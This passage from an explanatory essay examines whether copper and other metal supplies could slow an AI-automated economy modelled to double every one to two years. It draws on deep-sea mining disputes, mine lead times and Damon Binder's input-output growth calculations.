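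Opponents sued in September over TMC's earlier application, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November a federal court ruled that the government had broken the Endangered Species Act in preparing to lease seabed near the Mariana Islands (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court*, 2026). That ruling concerns American waters, not the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Other American waters are still being opened to exploration. A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

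Other countries might not recognise an American permit. In 2025 the ISA still had no agreed rules for commercial mining, and an opinion article, *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026), describes the American route as a way around UN protections. Japan belongs to the convention, so a Japanese refinery might hesitate to accept nodules collected without the ISA's permission.

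The evidence of damage comes from small tests. Scientists who sampled the seabed before and after the 2022 trial found 37% fewer small animals and 32% fewer species in the vehicle's tracks. Where only the drifting mud had settled, the number of animals did not clearly fall, but the mix of species changed. In 2023 British researchers returned to a strip that a test machine had cleared in 1979 and found its tracks still visible. Some small animals had come back, but few of the larger ones that live attached to the seabed. Mining permanently removes the habitat of animals that live on the nodules, because a nodule grows only a few millimetres in a million years. Nobody has measured the effects of mining thousands of square kilometres for years.

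### What robots and AI would speed up

Driverless trucks have the best measured results so far. The mining company Rio Tinto reported that each driverless truck at its Australian iron mines worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. These gains help with low-grade ore because a mine has to haul much more of it. But they are modest if the tonnage doubles, and hauling more ore adds no copper if the mill is already full.

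Robots that halved the construction time of a typical copper mine would save 14 months, while AI that halved the time spent on discovery, exploration and studies would save six years. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to choose where to drill, has been mapping a very rich copper deposit called Mingomba in Zambia since 2022. Earlier explorers had already found the deposit, and KoBold does not expect to begin mining until the early 2030s, so there is not yet a working mine from which to measure how many years AI saves.

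Cheap labour would help much more with mine waste and low-grade ore than with seabed nodules. It would lower the cost of sampling thousands of old waste heaps, sorting rock, and building mills and pipelines. Nodule collection already relies on remote-controlled vehicles and small crews. Its main costs are ships and refineries, so robots would help mostly by building those faster.

A lack of power or water can hold up a mine even if it has enough robots. The Escondida mine in Chile has had to desalinate seawater, which takes energy, and then pump it high into the mountains. The ore at Konkola in Zambia contains 3% copper, but miners there pump out about 400,000 cubic metres of water a day to keep the workings dry. Koppelaar and Koppelaar excluded Konkola from their analysis because it used so much energy. Robots could build the pumps and power lines, given enough copper and time, but communities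 that share the water would still have a say.

The chemistry of leaching is harder to speed up. AI might find an additive that stops the film forming on chalcopyrite, which could recover far more copper from old heaps than better trucks would. Companies test such additives by trickling acid through tall columns of crushed rock, often for a year or more. AI systems could run thousands of these tests at once, but would still have to wait for the acid to work.

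## An automated economy that doubles every year or two

In the largest buildout anyone has modelled, machines replace all human labour, including in mines and power stations, and their owners put most of the output into more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of articles by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that such an economy could double about once a year with present-day technology, or about every two years if people consumed much of what it made. Binder found that scarcer minerals would hardly slow this growth. Yet data centres alone, if they doubled every year, would use up the copper that other buyers could spare within two or three years. These findings conflict mostly because of how Binder's model treats mines.

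### What input-output tables record

The US government surveys what each industry buys from every other and publishes the results as input-output tables. Binder used the tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. One entry, for example, gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables give the value of each industry's machines and buildings and how fast they wear out. Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented this method, used it in 1945 to forecast America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, Binder notes.

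In a closed economy, everything the industries produce goes to one of four uses:

**x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c.**

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, B(dx/dt) is new equipment for expansion, and c is what people consume. Suppose people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, so the economy keeps the same mix of industries, v. Then

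**(I − A − D)v = gBv,**

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The left side is the output left over after production and repairs. The right side is the new equipment that growth at rate g requires. The g that solves this equation with a positive output from every industry is the fastest growth the economy can sustain, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g.

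Binder added two industries that the 2017 tables lack. One makes $30,000 robots that each work around the clock and replace about four full-time workers. The other runs data centres, where $425,000 of equipment and buildings replaces the thinking of about 130 workers.

### An economy with two industries

A toy economy with two industries shows how the growth rate follows from the tables. The metal industry needs half a machine for each tonne of metal it makes per year. The machine industry uses a tonne of metal in each machine it builds, and needs three-quarters of a machine for each machine it builds per year. Each year 10% of all machines wear out.

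Building 100 machines a year therefore takes 50 machines in the metal industry and 75 in the machine industry, or 125 in all. Of the 100 new machines, 12.5 replace worn-out ones and 87.5 are extra, so the economy grows at a rate of 87.5/125:

**g = 1/(0.5 + 0.75) − 0.1 = 0.70 a year.**

The automated economy doubles every 12 months. If poorer ore doubled the number of machines needed per tonne of metal, the growth rate g would fall to 0.47 a year and the doubling time would rise to 18 months.

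Starting with the wrong mix of industries can slow growth more than poor ore can. Suppose that only 25 of the 125 machines make metal, the other 100 build machines, and nobody can convert one kind into the other. The economy has metal for just 50 new machines a year, though its factories could build 133. If new metal plants could start work at once, putting every new machine into them would restore the balance in about six months, and metal output would rise from 50 tonnes a year to about 127. If the plants took three years to open, the economy could build only 50 machines a year until then and would grow by less than 80%, while a balanced economy would grow eightfold over the same period.

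### Costlier ore and slower construction

Binder's first article gives the growth rate once the economy has reached the best mix of industries. The table adds one cost at a time and assumes that factories run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, which Binder calls emergency utilization.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
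| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining with twice the capital, costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

If factories kept today's working hours, the last two doubling times would be about 18 months and three years. The cost of robots and computing has surprisingly little effect. If both cost ten times as much, the rate in the second row would fall only to 0.46.

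Binder tested the effect of poorer deposits by raising the amount of capital that each kind of mining needs. The starting rate in this table is 0.788.

| Industry that needs more capital | 2 times as much | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.643 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.233 |
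| All mining and drilling | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.166 |

Binder expects the first group to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year. Metal ores have so little effect on growth because mining is a small part of the economy, whereas the metal industry in the toy example uses 40% of all the machines.

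Oil is a more serious limit. Building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust it, so the economy would have to run on electricity. Binder estimates growth of 0.45 a year with solar panels and four-hour batteries, and 0.50 with nuclear power. Replacing fossil fuels would also raise electricity demand by 42%, and the extra power lines would need copper or aluminium.

Construction delays slow growth more than poor ore does. If buildings and other structures were finished an average of two years after builders paid for them, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. Binder thinks a delay of two or three months is realistic for robots that work around the clock. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders buy some materials at the start and others near the end.

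### The first years of the transition

America's present mix of industries is far from the best one for growth. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% of output to 6.7%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used a 71-industry version of the tables to find the fastest route to the new mix without lowering anyone's present consumption.

Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because America makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. At today's working hours, their output takes 4.3 years to double. Running everything day and night cuts that to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. The second doubling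 takes only about two more years.

The fast growth in metals depends on mines, because "primary metals" here means smelters, refineries and mills, which need ore or scrap. One country could import more ore, but the whole world cannot, and Binder keeps America's net trade constant anyway. The world's copper mines could raise output by at most a quarter if they used all their idle capacity. World steel use in 2025 was only about 7% below its 2021 level, so the steel industry's known spare capacity is also far too small for a doubling. World metal output could therefore hardly double in months, and any delay would also hold back the power stations, which need metal to be built.

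A slow start would leave more time to open mines. In a simpler calculation, investors put a fixed share of America's economic output into a separate automated economy, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13%, roughly what America now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, total output still doubles in about twelve. The seven extra years would be enough time to build a mine on a known deposit, and perhaps twice as long as needed.

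In Binder's transition model, tearing down existing buildings and machines for their parts saves at most a few months, even if builders can reuse almost everything. America has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, mostly in housing, offices, shops and hospitals. People are still using most of them, and a house contains little that helps to build a factory. Putting off purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods also makes almost no difference, because these goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

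But in this model metal is never scarce for long, so extra scrap is worth little. If slow mines held the economy back, old wiring would be worth more than Binder's result suggests. It would still add only modestly to supply, since scrapping an extra 1% of the copper in use each year would yield only a tenth as much copper as mines produce.

### How much copper a second economy needs

The model measures metal in dollars, so tonnes are a useful check. Binder estimates that about 800 million tonnes of copper have ever been mined and says nearly all of it is still in use. On those figures, doubling the world's buildings, grids and machines would take another 800 million tonnes, or about 35 years of mining at the present rate of 23 million tonnes a year.

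That is probably too high, because S&P Global estimates that just over 450 million tonnes are in use, and studies of copper flows find that much of the rest is in landfills or otherwise lost. Mining another 450 million tonnes would take about 20 years at the current rate, even if none of it went to maintaining the existing economy. The world bought about 28 million tonnes in 2025, including recycled metal, while products containing 8.4 million tonnes reached the end of their lives. The stock therefore grew by about 20 million tonnes, a pace at which it would double in 23 years.

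If an economy of today's design grew at Binder's rates, it would need far more copper than mines now produce. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, it would have to add about 360 million tonnes in the first year, nearly 16 times current annual mine output. At 0.32, it would need more than seven times current output. In both cases, the copper needed each year would keep growing as fast as the economy.

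The automated economy could need less copper because it would not have to copy houses, shops or household appliances. Machinery, power grids and data centres accounted for about 12 of the 28 million tonnes of copper used in 2025. If they hold a similar share of all the copper now in use, copying them would take about 200 million tonnes, or between eight and nine years of mining at present output. Replacing half of that copper with aluminium would cut the time to a little over four years. No plausible redesign would cut it to one year, so an economy that doubled every year would need much more mining well before it matched today's industrial base.

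Copper would also limit how long such growth could last. Binder cites estimates that miners might eventually extract five to six billion tonnes, including copper from undiscovered deposits. With 450 million tonnes in use today, that is enough for the economy to double between three and four times if it keeps using copper as it does now. Binder expects aluminium to replace copper in most electrical uses as copper becomes scarce.

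### Starting many mines at once

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* objected that mines open far too slowly for growth this fast. The reader cited more than a decade for exploration and studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. One author replied that the number of robots could still double every year if each three-year round of building expanded mining eightfold, and that this was affordable because mines need less capital than manufacturing does.

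The arithmetic is sound. Binder's third article, *Going Faster*, includes a one-industry model in which new capital starts working only after a delay of L years. If the economy would grow at rate a without the delay, its actual rate g satisfies

**g = a × e^(−gL).**

If a is 0.8 and L is three years, g is 0.31 and the economy doubles every 2.2 years. So even if everything, not just mines, took three years to build, the economy would double in less time than that.

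Mines are a small part of the economy, so waiting for them to be built should slow growth only a little. If a company spreads its spending on a mine evenly over the three years before it opens, the average dollar is spent a year and a half before opening. In an economy growing at a continuously compounded rate of 0.59 a year, that delay has the same effect as making the mine 2.4 times as expensive. According to Binder's results, even a fivefold increase in the capital needed for both groups of metal ores would lower growth by less than 6%.

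But someone has to order those mines before the demand exists. To be ready for three years of yearly doubling, mining companies would have to start building seven new mines of the same size for every existing one. If demand then doubled every two years instead, it would grow only 2.8-fold in those three years, and nearly two-thirds of the expanded capacity would be idle. Binder's transition model avoids this problem because a single planner chooses every investment and knows how the economy will develop. Real mining companies have just seen lithium prices collapse, so they would want guaranteed sales, and AI companies would have to offer those guarantees years in advance.

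The mines would also need known deposits. At 184 million tonnes a year, eight times today's output, the 980 million tonnes of copper reserves would last about five years, and the 2.1 billion tonnes of identified resources about eleven. That is enough for a first round of mines, although their owners would have to empty them much faster than usual. After a second eightfold expansion, to 64 times today's output, the identified copper resources would last less than a year and a half, while iron ore resources, which exceed 800 billion tonnes, would last about five years.

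Searching for new deposits makes little sense in an economy growing this fast. A dollar spent on exploration ten years before a mine opens could have grown about 365-fold elsewhere by then, at a continuously compounded return of 59% a year. Investors would do better to mine poorer ore that geologists have already found. AI could change this by making exploration much faster.

The need for spare capital is easier to meet. The reader also asked who would finance so many mines once AI had driven up interest rates. The author replied that the owners of advanced AI would have enormous revenues and could build the equipment themselves. That seems right once there are plenty of robots, but at the start the mines would compete for machinery and metal with the factories and data centres they were meant to supply.

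The argument therefore holds for common metals with well-studied deposits, as long as someone orders the mines early enough. It doesn't apply to the years before the first new mines open.

### How the model's shortcuts affect the result

Binder's first two articles use the same delays for mines as for other industries, which makes growth look too fast, especially during the transition. The third article gives each industry its own construction time and adds time to bring a finished mine into operation. With the delays shortened to what AI might achieve, growth is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 using similar general delays. But this version assumes that AI eliminates all permitting time, and it includes no time for exploration. It reasonably describes building mines on known deposits in a country whose government wants them.

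Measuring metal in dollars also overstates the growth rate, because it treats a dollar's worth of one metal as interchangeable with a dollar's worth of another. The tables combine copper with nickel, lead and zinc, and iron with gold and silver. A shortage of dysprosium would barely appear in them. The rare earths in a humanoid robot make up only about 0.3% of Binder's assumed price, but a manufacturer without them would have to redesign the robot's motors.

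A third shortcut has the opposite effect, making lasting scarcity look more costly than it would be. Binder assumes that each industry keeps using the same materials in the same proportions, so industries in the model cannot replace copper with aluminium or rare-earth magnets with ferrite. Overall, the model is probably too optimistic about the first few years, when particular metals could run short, and less so about later growth, when engineers have had time to redesign products.

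Growth could also be faster than in the first two articles, which would make it harder to open mines in time. The third article considers cheaper machines that wear out sooner, production without offices or other facilities for people, and older methods that used more labour and less equipment. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is that the economy would double every four to eight months. Recycling would help little at that speed. Even if the economy doubled only once a year, scrap from five-year-old machines could supply at most about 3% of the metal needed for new ones of the same design.

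### Where reallocation runs out

Davidson and Hadshar accept that the time needed to build new capacity will eventually limit growth. They argue in a footnote that this happens only once there are more robots than the world's existing physical capital could produce. Until then, people can keep redirecting more of that capital to making robots. The same reasoning gives a limit for copper. An automated economy that contains K tonnes of copper and grows at rate g needs gK tonnes of new copper a year, ignoring replacements. If it can take a share s_max of the world's yearly supply F, reallocation is enough until

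**K = s_max × F / g.**

The table applies this to the 28 million tonnes of copper the world used in 2025. It starts with today's data centres, which contain about 5.3 million tonnes at 35 tonnes per megawatt. The three shares are the cautious estimate for data centres, the generous estimate for data centres, and the American military's share in 1944.

| Largest share of copper | Doubling every 14 months | Doubling every 26 months | Doubling time at which it lasts 4 years |
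|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 million tonnes, after 6 months | 13 million tonnes, after 2.8 years | 31 months |
| 30% | 14 million tonnes, after 1.7 years | 26 million tonnes, after 5 years | 23 months |
| 77% | 37 million tonnes, after 3.3 years | 67 million tonnes, after 8 years | 16 months |

A mine on an already studied deposit takes about four years to open. The last column gives the doubling time at which an automated economy would run out of copper to reallocate just as mines ordered at the start began producing. With 30% of the world's copper, that doubling time is 23 months. With the same share, an economy that doubled every 14 months would have to slow down for more than two years, unless it found other copper or used much more aluminium. Wartime controls would shorten the slowdown to less than a year.

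The automated economy would reach these limits early in its growth. At the 30% limit, it would contain only 3% to 6% as much copper as the world now has in use. The new mines would also have to be large. The economy would by then be using 8.4 million tonnes of copper a year, and its next doubling would require another 8.4 million a year, more than a third of what all copper mines now produce.

Magnet supply would limit robot production somewhat later. In Binder's transition model, America has about 20 million robots after four years of running factories day and night, and hundreds of millions after eight. If the number doubles every year, robot makers would be building about 28 million a year by the fifth year, the most that 30% of the world's present NdPr supply allows. High gearing and ferrite magnets would raise the limit to about 185 million robots a year and postpone the shortage until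 around the eighth year. Rare-earth mines have an average lead time of eight years, so one announced at the start of the transition would open at about that time, but the shortage would come sooner if other countries built robots just as quickly.
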